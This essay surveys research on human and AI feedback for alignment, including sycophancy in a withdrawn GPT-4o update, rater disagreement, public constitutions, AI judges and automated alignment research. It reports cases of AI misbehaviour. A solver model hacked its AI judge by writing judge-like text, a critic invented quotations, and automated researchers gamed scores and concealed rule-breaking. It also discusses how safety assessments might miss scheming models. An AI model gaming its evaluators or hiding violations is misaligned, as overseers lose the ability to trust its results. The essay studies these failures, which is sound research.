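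The programming result relies on a stand-in for human feedback. There weren't enough human judgements to train a reward model, so Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest available tests. This reward matched the students' verdicts almost as well as the students matched one another. The models were also far weaker than today's, and people with more time might have caught more errors. A stronger model could give fewer wrong answers, but it could also defend them more convincingly.

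### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong with an update that made its model more sycophantic. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, the episode can't show how much the ratings contributed.

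It is clearer why the checks failed. The model did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it went with the users' approval over the testers' doubts. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when test results and user feedback looked good.

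The trial could hardly have settled the matter, because people may well give good ratings to a model that flatters them. The expert testers had less data, but they were addressing the better question of whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended.

### Why raters approve, and whether to ask them something else

A preference dataset can show that agreeable replies win more often, but not why. One rater may prefer bad advice about antibiotics because they believe antibiotics cure colds. Another may have no idea and choose the reply that sounds surer. A third may know the advice is wrong but find the correction rude. All three produce the same entry in the data, but the first two need better information, while the third might choose differently if asked which reply is more accurate.

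Shapira and colleagues suspect that the first problem is worse when people rate replies to their own prompts, since anyone who writes a mistaken prompt probably believes the mistake. Chatbot Arena users, who vote on replies to their own prompts, preferred misplaced agreement on moral and personal matters by a large margin, which fits this idea. But the overall preference for agreement was slightly stronger in HH-RLHF. The collections also differ in their topics, models and instructions, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of who wrote the prompt.

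An experiment could test whether raters' preference for agreement depends on the question they are asked and on whether they wrote the prompt. Researchers could show the same set of replies to two randomly assigned groups, asking one which replies they prefer and the other which would leave the user better informed. Half of each group could judge replies to their own prompts, and the other half replies to a stranger's. If the question about information removed most of the preference for agreement, developers could reduce the problem by changing what they ask raters.

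Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that asking raters better questions would be only a partial remedy, because raters can report only what they know. The raters in their study missed errors in confident replies even when asked specifically about factual errors.

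## Surveys and deliberation about whose values to use

Some disagreements between raters would remain even if better information corrected every mistake, such as the belief that antibiotics cure colds. In the care-home example, suppose 70 of 100 raters regard care homes as a normal part of old age and choose the reply that encourages the move 80% of the time. The other 30 believe children should look after their parents at home and choose that reply only 10% of the time. Across all the comparisons, raters choose the encouraging reply 59% of the time.

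A reward model trained only on the pooled choices scores the encouraging reply slightly higher, by about 0.36 in the Bradley-Terry formula. Training a model on these scores then amplifies the difference. In the idealised version of RLHF that Shapira and colleagues analyse, with a β of 5, a model that began by giving the two replies equally often would end up giving the encouraging one 86% of the time. The minority, who chose the other reply nine times out of ten, would get it about one time in seven. The majority's view of family duty would win without anyone having decided that it should, because the training treats the minority's choices like careless clicks.

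Averaging and juries can help with factual questions, but a question of value may have no right answer that a larger crowd could get closer to. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) criticizes the usual definition of alignment for mentioning human values without specifying whose. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), an analysis of 94 alignment papers, calls the question of whose values to use under-examined.

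### How much preferences differ

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records who gave each rating, which most feedback datasets don't. In late 2023 the researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, including samples meant to match the UK and US populations. Participants described their background and what they wanted from a chatbot. Most then held six conversations: two on any subject, two about their values and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered each opening message, and the participant rated the answers on a sliding scale.

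Participants largely agreed that a chatbot should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They were much more divided about whether it should reflect their values, with ratings spread widely around an average of 54.

The ranking of the models depended on who rated them. Mistral-7b placed seven positions higher among participants in Africa than overall, and Llama-7b placed seven lower in Asia. Some of these shifts may be chance, because rankings based on only 100 people varied a good deal. Participants also discussed different topics, but even when religious and irreligious participants asked the same question, such as whether God exists, they preferred different answers.

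Kirk and colleagues then simulated letting a small panel choose one model for everyone. The US sample as a whole tended to rate the chosen model higher when the panel was 100 white Americans than when it was 100 representative people, but non-white participants were worse off. A developer who tracked only average satisfaction would therefore prefer the less representative panel. The model that did best in the US sample was still a participant's favourite only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others.

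All the participants were English-speaking online workers, and the sample leaned white, Western and educated. The full range of disagreement is probably wider.

### A constitution from the public

PRISM documents disagreement but doesn't say what a developer should do about it. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on public participation in technology, tried having members of the public write a model's principles. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,002 US adults proposed rules for a chatbot and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals through Polis, an online platform for this purpose. After the researchers removed duplicate, offensive and irrelevant proposals, 275 remained.

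Software sorted the participants into two opinion groups by how they voted. Each rule's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. If one group makes up 70% of participants, a rule with 90% support in that group and 20% in the other has 69% support overall but scores only 0.18. A rule with 65% support in each group has 65% support overall but scores 0.42. To enter the constitution, a rule needed a score of about 0.72, equivalent to roughly 85% agreement in each group.

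*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The scoring method partly answers the objection, because either group can block a rule, however small the group is. But it protects only minorities that the software detects. Suppose 5% of participants reject a rule on religious grounds but otherwise vote like the larger group. If 95% of everyone else accepts the rule, it still scores 0.84 and is included.

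Requiring broad agreement also leaves out whatever the groups disagree about, which may be where a developer most needs guidance. In this case there was less disagreement than one might expect. On the median proposal, the gap between the shares who agreed and disagreed was 75 percentage points.

About half the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public one put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution. They did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions measured. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why scientists think the landing was real, while the other model declined to answer.

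Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. For example, the public constitution favours both the friendliest response and the most objective one, which may conflict when someone asks for an opinion on their poetry.

### What focus groups add

A vote shows how many people accept a rule but not what they have in mind when they do. In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held eight online focus groups with 44 people from four historically marginalised groups in the United States: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Participants rated sample chatbot conversations for appropriateness, discussed them with a moderator and rated them again. The researchers turned the participants' comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked that the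 rules were faithful to the comments.

In one sample conversation, a user from a rural part of Southeast Asia asks about a doctoral scholarship. The chatbot says the user is probably eligible, then reverses its answer when told that the user has worked as a software engineer for five years. One participant wanted it to say that it couldn't tell and direct the user to someone who could. There was also concern that a hasty "no" might put someone off higher education. The discussion showed how a chatbot could fail these users while appearing to follow a rule that almost everyone would vote for, "be helpful".

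Bergman and colleagues compared the focus groups' rules with those that developers had published for three models, Claude, Sparrow and Llama 2. Impartiality accounted for 21% of the classifications in the focus-group rules and at most 4% in the developers' rules. Avoiding harm accounted for 11% in the focus-group rules and 31% to 73% in the developers' rules. The gap on harm may partly reflect the choice of sample replies, because the researchers left out obviously toxic ones, which gave participants less reason to ask for rules against them. The study also had only 44 participants, too few to show how common any view is in communities of millions.

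### Deliberation can change the majority

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues studied what happens to people's views when an AI mediates between them. The 5,734 UK participants discussed public policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, usually in groups of five. Each member privately wrote an opinion. A system called the Habermas Machine then drafted statements for the whole group, predicted how each member would rank them and showed the group those likely to rank highest overall. The members ranked these, criticised the winner and received revised versions.

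Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The human mediators had some training and could earn a bonus for winning, but they weren't professionals. The groups also became less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the percentages for and against a position, and that gap grew by about eight points. In a group of five, one person moving from the minority to the majority widens the gap by 40 points, so the increase equals roughly one such switch in every five discussions. People who only read one another's opinions showed no such change.

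The revised statements gave minority opinions more weight (36%) than the minority's average share of a group (29%). Even so, the majority gained supporters more often than the minority did.

A further 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, took part in a virtual citizens' assembly with the same system. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%, while views on Brexit didn't change. A developer who wanted a model to reflect public opinion on asylum would have found majority support only after the discussion. Participants had thought more about the question by then, but they had heard no expert testimony and the system didn't check facts. Neither figure can simply be treated as what the public thinks. Reflective equilibrium has the same difficulty even for a single person.

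The later essay *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* notes that there has been little empirical work on how well language models support deliberation, so it is too early to say how well such mediation works in general.

### What reached deployed models

The clearest effect of the public process on a model in public use was small. Anthropic added one principle from it, encouraging respect for disability rights, to the constitution for the Claude 3 models, which it released in 2024. Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3* lists Constitutional AI among the methods used to train them. In January 2026, a new constitution drafted by Anthropic's staff replaced the earlier list of principles. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* calls this document the final authority on how Claude should behave and says that publishing it lets people give useful feedback, which is a weaker role than voting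 on what goes into it.

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible replies to each of several prompts on sensitive subjects. An AI model ranked the same replies according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. People agreed with the AI's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

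The 80% figure is hard to interpret. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model's training on human preference data may have affected how it read the Spec. An average also doesn't show whether the disagreements were scattered or came mostly from the same people.

OpenAI adopted some of the changes that the rankings suggested and rejected or postponed others. One of the adopted changes concerned political content, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). OpenAI's reviewers weighed dangers that the participants had no reason to consider, such as mass political persuasion. That is a sensible reason to overrule a survey, but it means the company decided which public preferences counted. OpenAI also didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

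A change to the Spec doesn't prove that ChatGPT behaves differently. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the Spec describes intended behaviour and that training may lag behind it.

### Alternatives to preferences as the target

Some theorists think AI alignment should not aim at preferences at all. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2025) reject the common assumptions that aligning an AI with one person means satisfying that person's preferences as far as possible, and that aligning it with many people means doing the same for their combined preferences. They argue that an AI should instead meet standards suited to its social role, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. For example, a user with a cold may prefer to hear that leftover antibiotics will help. A good medical adviser would still say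 they won't, and on this view a chatbot in that role should too.

One objection is that people disagree about roles too. Some want an adviser on care homes to stay neutral, while others want it to speak up for the parent. If the people affected have to settle the standard, somebody must still decide who counts as affected and how to combine their views. Combining views may be easier for general standards than for particular replies, since Polis participants agreed about most proposals. But people who all vote for impartiality may still disagree about which reply is impartial.

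*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine et al., 2025) starts from contractualism, the idea that the right principles are those that different parties would agree to through a fair process. This rules out one party imposing its view. But an AI can't hold a negotiation before every action, so the paper argues that it should use approximations that take less effort, and spend more effort where accuracy matters more. Suppose an AI agent manages bookings for a shared laboratory machine. It might normally go by who booked first. If one person's samples are about to spoil, it could estimate what the other users would agree to. Before changing the rules for the whole year, it should probably ask them.

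It is hard to know whether an approximation is any good when the real negotiation never happens. An agent could wrongly conclude that everyone would agree to something, and the people it had misjudged might never find out. One possible check comes from the Habermas Machine, which predicts how group members will rank its statements. The members then rank them, so researchers can compare the predictions with the actual rankings. This tests predictions about a five-person group, though, not about everyone a decision affects.

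A deeper objection is that contractualism is itself a contested moral view. Someone who believes religious law settles a question won't accept that a fair agreement could settle it differently. Levine and colleagues acknowledge other targets, including religious doctrines, and caution that approximations might not suit those equally well. Somebody therefore has to choose the target before deciding how to approximate it.

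### Values that change through use

Surveys and negotiations both assume that people's values exist before the AI does anything. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences while interacting with AI. Suppose the care-home chatbot keeps encouraging the move 86% of the time, and in five years the share of raters who prefer that reply rises from 59% to 85%. We couldn't tell from the ratings whether the chatbot had helped people think the question through or had worn down a view of family duty that many of them used to hold.

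This argument is theoretical, and the direct evidence is thin. In Tessler and colleagues' experiments, participants reported after 30% of discussions that their view had moved closer to the group's. Group agreement didn't change in this way when participants only read other people's opinions, so the mediation seems to have mattered. But an exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator had written the winning statement, so the cause may be a good summary, regardless of who writes it.

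Tessler and colleagues also measured opinions about policy immediately after about an hour of discussion, which doesn't show that months of using a chatbot change deeper values, such as what people think they owe their parents. To test that, researchers could randomly assign people to assistants with different constitutions for several months and ask about their values before, during and some time after. A lasting difference between the groups would be evidence that the assistants had caused it.

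### Who gets to decide

Even after a perfect survey of the hundred raters in the care-home example, the developer would have to choose how to combine their answers. A majority vote favours encouraging the move, while a veto for each group would probably favour a reply that sets out both views. The developer could ask people which rule they prefer, but would then need a rule for counting those answers. Research can establish what people endorse, how strongly, and how far a given procedure changes their minds, but not whether the 70 are entitled to overrule the 30.

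Companies currently decide whose values their AI models follow. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a critique of Claude's constitution, objects that the document puts Anthropic above everyone else and is so thorough that it makes questions look settled when they should remain open to democratic debate. OpenAI makes nearly the opposite argument about its Model Spec, saying that if the only instruction were to be helpful and safe, the public would have nothing specific to dispute. Both points seem right. A detailed document makes a company's choices easier to criticise but gives critics no power over those choices.

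Developers could avoid some of these conflicts by letting each user choose the values their assistant follows. That works well enough for tone or humour, where the user bears most of the consequences. In the care-home case, the person asking might get the advice they prefer, but the parent who has to move didn't choose the assistant's values.

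## Whether AI feedback can replace human judges

A serious objection to bringing social scientists into alignment is that the flaws of human raters may soon matter very little if AI models can judge one another. An AI judgement costs less than a cent, and an AI judge doesn't get bored after many comparisons. In the rating studies by Jain and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues, the AI was already more accurate on average than the people, though the two made different mistakes. A computer can check many programs and sums without any judge, and a model can apply written principles to questions of advice or tone. Irving and Askell expected findings about human judges to stay useful because people change less than algorithms do. A critic can use the same premise to argue that if AI judges improve every year and people don't, developers will have less reason each year to consult people.

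In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind team suggests that AI feedback could become "a dominant paradigm" for training on tasks without known answers. The team also thinks it would be natural for each generation of models to judge the next.

Developers now use AI feedback alongside human feedback, but they disclose too little to show how far, if at all, it has replaced human judges. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that where a program can't check the answer, training still relies substantially on labels from human experts, ratings from AI models, or both, citing 2025 technical reports from Moonshot AI and Alibaba's Qwen team. It adds that attempts to make AI ratings more reliable often bring human experts back to write scoring guides and select data. Anthropic uses Claude models to rank responses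 against its constitution, while OpenAI added a reward based on users' ratings in 2025.

### Training against an AI judge

The Google DeepMind team tested AI feedback on mathematics problems whose answers they knew, so they could measure exactly when it went wrong. A Gemini model wrote solutions. A smaller Gemini model, which stayed fixed throughout, read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and the share of favourable votes was the reward. The team did not use the known answers in this training.

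When the solver had no opponent, its reward kept rising while its answers got worse. By about a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text written as if it came from the judge or a critic. The judge's written responses meanwhile shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. A developer without the answers would have seen only the rising reward, and might well have continued training.

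The team then trained the same model to play a second role, a critic that argues the solution is wrong. If the solver received 0.75, the critic received 0.25. With the critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the solver's accuracy held near its peak of 74.7%. This compares with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when the team rewarded right answers directly, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. Keeping accuracy near its peak probably matters more than the extra two points, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

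In early trials the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. Limiting the critic to 150 words or fewer fixed this, but such a limit can stop a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. The team thinks debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players in some such way. When the team weakened the judge, the critic started inventing quotations, though letting the solver reply partly made up for the judge's weakness.

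No person judged solutions during training, so this result is evidence that AI feedback can replace human judges. But it comes from problems with a clear right answer. The team expects an AI judge to have more trouble telling sound arguments from merely plausible ones when there is no clear right answer.

### When AI judges rely too much on a critic

Elasky and colleagues had weaker models judge stronger models' answers to programming problems and logic puzzles, without training either. In three of five pairings, adding a critic raised the judge's macro-F1 score by 7 to 16 points compared with hearing only from the model that had written the answer. In the other two it made no difference. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge can't score well by approving everything. Where the critic helped, judges approved fewer wrong answers. Approving a wrong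 answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one, because it rewards bad work.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge did its own checking in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. Human raters who saw an AI fact-checker's explanation and verdict seem to have relied on them too much in a similar way. Replacing people with models therefore doesn't get rid of over-reliance. The methods researchers use to measure it in people, such as looking separately at cases where the adviser is wrong, should work on AI judges too.

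In the three successful pairings, judges that saw the critic's view scored within three points of the critic, so a developer who trusted the critic could have used its verdicts directly with similar results. A separate judge is most valuable when the critic might be misleading, but Elasky and colleagues didn't train their critics to win, so the experiment can't show how well the judges would have handled critics trained that way.

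### AI judges that share a mistake

People became more accurate after reading the debates about science and technology in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. Most AI judges did not.

| AI judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |

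Only the change for GPT-5.2 was statistically significant. Three small open models all became less accurate, one of them by 25 points.

These figures partly support replacing human judges. Even after its accuracy fell, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 79% of the time, compared with about 60% for people who had read a debate. The models' training data probably contained the facts already, so the debates had little to add. Models would not have that advantage on a question nobody has answered yet.

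Carro and colleagues tested whether debate could correct AI judges that had been instructed to hold a false belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 4% before the debates to 20% afterwards, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13% to 8%. The judges may have kept their false beliefs partly because the instructions told them to answer from the assigned point of view, though also to revise it if given good reasons.

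They also put judges with true and false beliefs on the same panel and had them discuss the debate. On panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to agree, the figures were 54% and 5%. Minority judges gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones (26% versus 18% of the time), though that difference could be due to chance.

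When Carro and colleagues drew seven judges from five models, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%, while the accuracy of panels made up of seven copies of one model fell from 51% to 48%. On the mixed panels, judges in the minority were more likely to give up a wrong answer (28%) than a right one (11%). But these judges also had different demographic personas, so it's unclear whether the models or the personas made the difference. If it was the models, a developer that used only its own models would miss much of the benefit.

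### Automating alignment research

Alignment researchers also have to judge what to try and whether it worked, and AI models have begun to take over some of that work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and set them to reduce ten failures in small models, including sycophancy, deception and unsupported claims. Five automated researchers worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed training methods, ran each one for about half an hour and saw the trained model's scores on three to five benchmarks (standard tests). The overall score was a geometric mean, so a method that made no progress on one benchmark scored zero however well it did on the others.

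For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved results on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen. Human researchers had proposed ideas for seven of the failures, and the best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favored the automated researchers, because the 28 people had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't test and revise it, while each automated result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Still, starting an automated run from a human idea didn't improve its results, so the automated researchers may not have needed human guidance on methods.

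They did depend on earlier human decisions about what to measure. The sycophancy benchmarks, for example, penalise giving in to a user's stated belief. If they miss a subtler habit, such as burying an objection in praise, a method could score perfectly without correcting it. The choice of benchmark also affects how widely an improvement applies, since methods developed on only one benchmark didn't carry over to others. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, AI searches for promising methods, and people refine those methods. Monitoring also found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs. Some automated researchers resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance, and others concealed that they had broken a rule.

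*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) reports another success on work with measurable results. On eight fixed research problems in AI development, Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments more efficiently than the best human expert on each. Its advantage was equivalent to having 2.3 times as much computing power (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost about a thirtieth as much.

### Choosing what to research

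AI models have done worse when there is no measurable result to aim for. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 had written the proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field had scored them. The right answer was the proposal that a confident researcher had scored at least two points higher on a five-point scale. Other researchers' scores agreed with these answers an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the rest were near the 50% expected from guessing. The rest included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of AI agents, so progress on other tasks doesn't seem to have made models better at judging research proposals.

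The 77% makes people look more reliable than they are, though. When the researchers scored proposals alone, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues then had them discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. After this discussion, the researchers agreed on 68% of the judgements they made with strong confidence, and on more where the scores were far apart. The benchmark therefore contains the cases on which people were most likely to agree, and the models had no discussion. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is also uncertain by about ten points either way.

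Some of the models' trouble came from giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When the two proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 69% of the time. A better prompt or further training might therefore close part of the gap.

A harder limitation is that TASTE measures agreement with experienced researchers, not whether the research they preferred would have turned out better. Baig and colleagues explain that human judgement has to serve as the ground truth for the tasks that are hardest to check. A model with better judgement than the researchers would score lower wherever it disagreed with them.

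In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models propose research based on the literature up to 2025, then judged more than 90,000 proposals against what the same fields published in 2026. The models matched the fields' broad directions but did far worse on concrete approaches. That could reflect poor judgement, but a good idea that nobody pursued would also have counted against the models.

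In social science, *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) similarly reports that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. If that holds more widely, AI could soon design many of the experiments on human judges that Irving and Askell wanted social scientists to work on, but people would still have to decide which ones are worth running.

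Judging finished research is difficult for AI too. Inc. Russia describes a Carnegie Mellon test in which GPT-6 Astra assessed AI-written research on open scientific problems. Scientists always agreed with its verdicts on the direction of the work, but they agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two thirds of the time.

### Why approval doesn't establish correctness

A laboratory that wants to know whether its next model is scheming can't safely release the model and wait to see whether it does serious harm. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on deliberately flawed models, and then judge what the evidence shows overall, without clear criteria for success. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the researchers' conclusion could be disastrously wrong even if none of the AI agents helping with the research is scheming.

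One danger is that the studies share a mistake. Suppose ten studies find no sign of scheming, and each had a 20% chance of missing it. If their mistakes were independent, the chance of all ten missing a scheming model would be about one in ten million. But suppose half of each study's 20% comes from the same assumption about how models work, which has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, all ten studies miss the scheming model, so the chance of that is at least one in ten. Each study's stated uncertainty could be correct, and a combined estimate that assumed independence would still be wrong by a factor of a million.

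Using AI agents as researchers could make this worse. Agents with the same weights and training are likely to share blind spots, and they can produce papers faster than people can review them. They may also make mistakes that reviewers don't think to look for because people rarely make them. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested.

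Training these agents on human feedback wouldn't solve the problem, because people would approve any mistakes they missed. AI feedback could have the same problem if the AI judge learned from those people's judgments.

This argument applies to human judges as much as to AI judges. If people can't tell whether a safety assessment is sound, having a person sign it doesn't make it sound. Expertise may not be enough either. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance thought to carry light waves, until experiments and a better theory led them to abandon it. Physicists could correct this mistake because they kept testing and revising their ideas. Alignment researchers might not get that chance if their first serious mistake is to release a dangerous model.

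Human and AI judges therefore both need checking against something other than approval. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using finished research projects whose results came out after a model's training data ends, and treating those results as the answers. A laboratory could show people, AI judges and mixed teams the same projects as they stood when half finished, and see who best predicts the results. This would show which judges to trust on that kind of question, though perhaps not on questions about models more capable than any that exist.

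### What people still judge

Oversight still depends on human judgement in the end, because people write the principles and build the tests. This is a natural reply to the replacement objection, but the amount of judging involved varies greatly.

| Method | What people judge |
|---|---|
| RLHF | Each comparison that trains the reward model |
| AI feedback from written principles | The wording of the principles, and perhaps a sample of the results |
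| Answers that a program checks | Whether the check measures the right thing |
| Automated work on known failures | Which failures matter and which benchmarks measure them |
| AI-written safety assessments | Whether to believe the assessment and release the model |

When the question is what people want, human judgement is the final check. An AI judge can predict whether a family would approve of a chatbot's advice about a care home, but the family's actual opinion determines whether the prediction is right. The accuracy of such predictions may also be limited. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, based on more than 100,000 human comparisons of AI models, reports that efforts to predict people's preferences stalled at 66% accuracy. Prolific sells access to human raters, so it has an interest in this result. The limit may also reflect disagreement among people, in which case replacing the AI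 judge with another person wouldn't improve accuracy.

People also make the final decision when they put together a safety assessment themselves, which Bowkis and colleagues expect in the early stages of automation. At a later stage, agents would write most of the assessment and people would review it, much as a funding body reviews the results of a grant. People would still give the final approval, but agents would have made most of the judgements behind the assessment.

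The claim is much weaker for AI feedback based on written principles. Someone who writes "avoid needless harm" has not judged any of the million comparisons in which a model applies those words. Spot checks help people find common faults but usually miss rare ones. If people check 1,000 of those comparisons at random, a fault that affects one in 100 will turn up about ten times. A fault that affects one in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of turning up, and the checker would still have to recognise it.

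The objection is probably right that developers will need fewer ordinary ratings, but each remaining human judgement will affect more of the training. If an AI judge's instructions favour long replies and the person writing them doesn't notice, the mistake affects every comparison. Many experiments on human judges have asked members of the public short questions, which reveals little about how an expert drafts such instructions or weighs a safety assessment. The ten researchers in TASTE are closer to the people whose judgement developers would still need, and before they talked to one another, they agreed barely more often than they would have by chance.

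## Whether research on people can keep pace with AI

Even if developers still need human judgement, research on it may come too late to help them much. This objection can take three forms: studies may take too long to run, their results may stop applying when new models replace the ones studied, or powerful AI may arrive before even quick and lasting results can change anything. Each needs its own reply, since running a study faster doesn't keep its results from becoming outdated.

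### One study's calendar

Models change fast, as the debate experiment by Carro and colleagues shows. In it, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued in front of human and AI judges. Opus 4.5 ranked second of 148 tracked models when Anthropic released it and has since fallen to 61st of 240, according to Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.5*. The dates below come from that page and from Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

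| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Anthropic releases Opus 4.5 |
| 15 June 2026 | Anthropic retires Claude Sonnet 4, one of the study's AI judges |
| 22 September 2026 | Anthropic releases Opus 5.5, the fifth Opus model since 4.5 |
| October 2026 | The paper appears |
| 23 November 2026 | Anthropic announces that it will retire Opus 4.5 |
| 22 January 2027 | Opus 4.5 is due to retire |

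The paper came out less than eleven months after the debater was released, which is quick for academic work. Only part of that work was research on people, since the team also collected more than 75,000 verdicts from AI judges and got the paper through peer review at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. But five newer Opus models came out in that time, about one every two months.

Anthropic acknowledges that retiring models also takes away researchers' access to models they need for comparisons. From late January, nobody will be able to generate new debates with Opus 4.5 through Anthropic's own service, though some other cloud providers set their own dates. But the debates are text, and Carro and colleagues have published their data, so another team could show the same debates to new judges years from now. The consultancy sessions are harder to repeat because participants questioned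 the adviser as they went along, and new participants would ask questions that aren't in the saved transcripts.

### How many people a study needs

The size of a study depends heavily on the size of the effect it has to detect. The 8.6-point shift that Liu and colleagues found in their detective-story debates means that, in an evenly balanced case, a suspect gets 58.6% of the verdicts when the side accusing him uses the rhetoric and 41.4% when the other side does, a gap of 17.2 points. The number of judges needed on each side of that comparison is

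*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.586 × 0.414 + 0.414 × 0.586) / 0.172² ≈ 129

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (the study's power). The middle term measures how much individual verdicts vary. The study therefore needed about 130 people per side.

Liu and colleagues planned for 160 judgments per side with all four kinds of rhetoric combined, which was enough. For each kind separately, they planned for only 40 per side, from eight debates with five judges each. That gives only about a 35% chance of detecting a shift of 8.6 points.

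Giving each kind of rhetoric 130 judges per side would take 1,040 people. Finding out which kind works best would take far more, because the estimates for the strongest and weakest kinds were only 4 points apart. Confirming a difference that small between just two kinds would take roughly 4,800 people.

Online recruitment is fast. Liu and colleagues collected 400 submissions in 14 days, even though they deliberately slowed recruitment by opening the study in four stages so that they could check the data as it came in. At that pace, recruiting 1,040 people would take about five weeks, and recruiting 4,800 would take about 24. Each participant earned $4.50 for about 15 minutes' work, plus 50 cents for naming the culprit. A study of 4,800 people would therefore cost at most $24,000 before the recruitment platform's fees. That is a small expense for an AI company, but it might matter to an academic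 team. Liu and colleagues halved their planned $1 bonus to save money.

So speed is a weak objection to experiments in which members of the public do one short task, but a stronger one to other kinds of research on people. Experts are scarce, and developers will increasingly depend on their judgement. Groups are hard to assemble. For their group discussions, Carro and colleagues had to get two to four strangers into a chat room at the same time, with one of the authors coordinating, and they adjusted the pay partly to encourage people to turn up promptly. A study of whether six months with a chatbot changes what people value takes at least six months.

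### Which results expire

*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* answers its second objection with "The algorithms may change; humans will not." In context, this is a modest claim that some lessons about people would still apply if the debate method were replaced. Irving and Askell were thinking more of new training methods than of a new model every two months.

Their reply is strongest for findings about people alone, such as anchoring and the lapses of attention that come with watching for rare failures. The next model is unlikely to prevent these lapses, and Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation" still fits people who supervise coding agents. Exact figures go out of date sooner, since the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught must depend partly on how the tool displays them.

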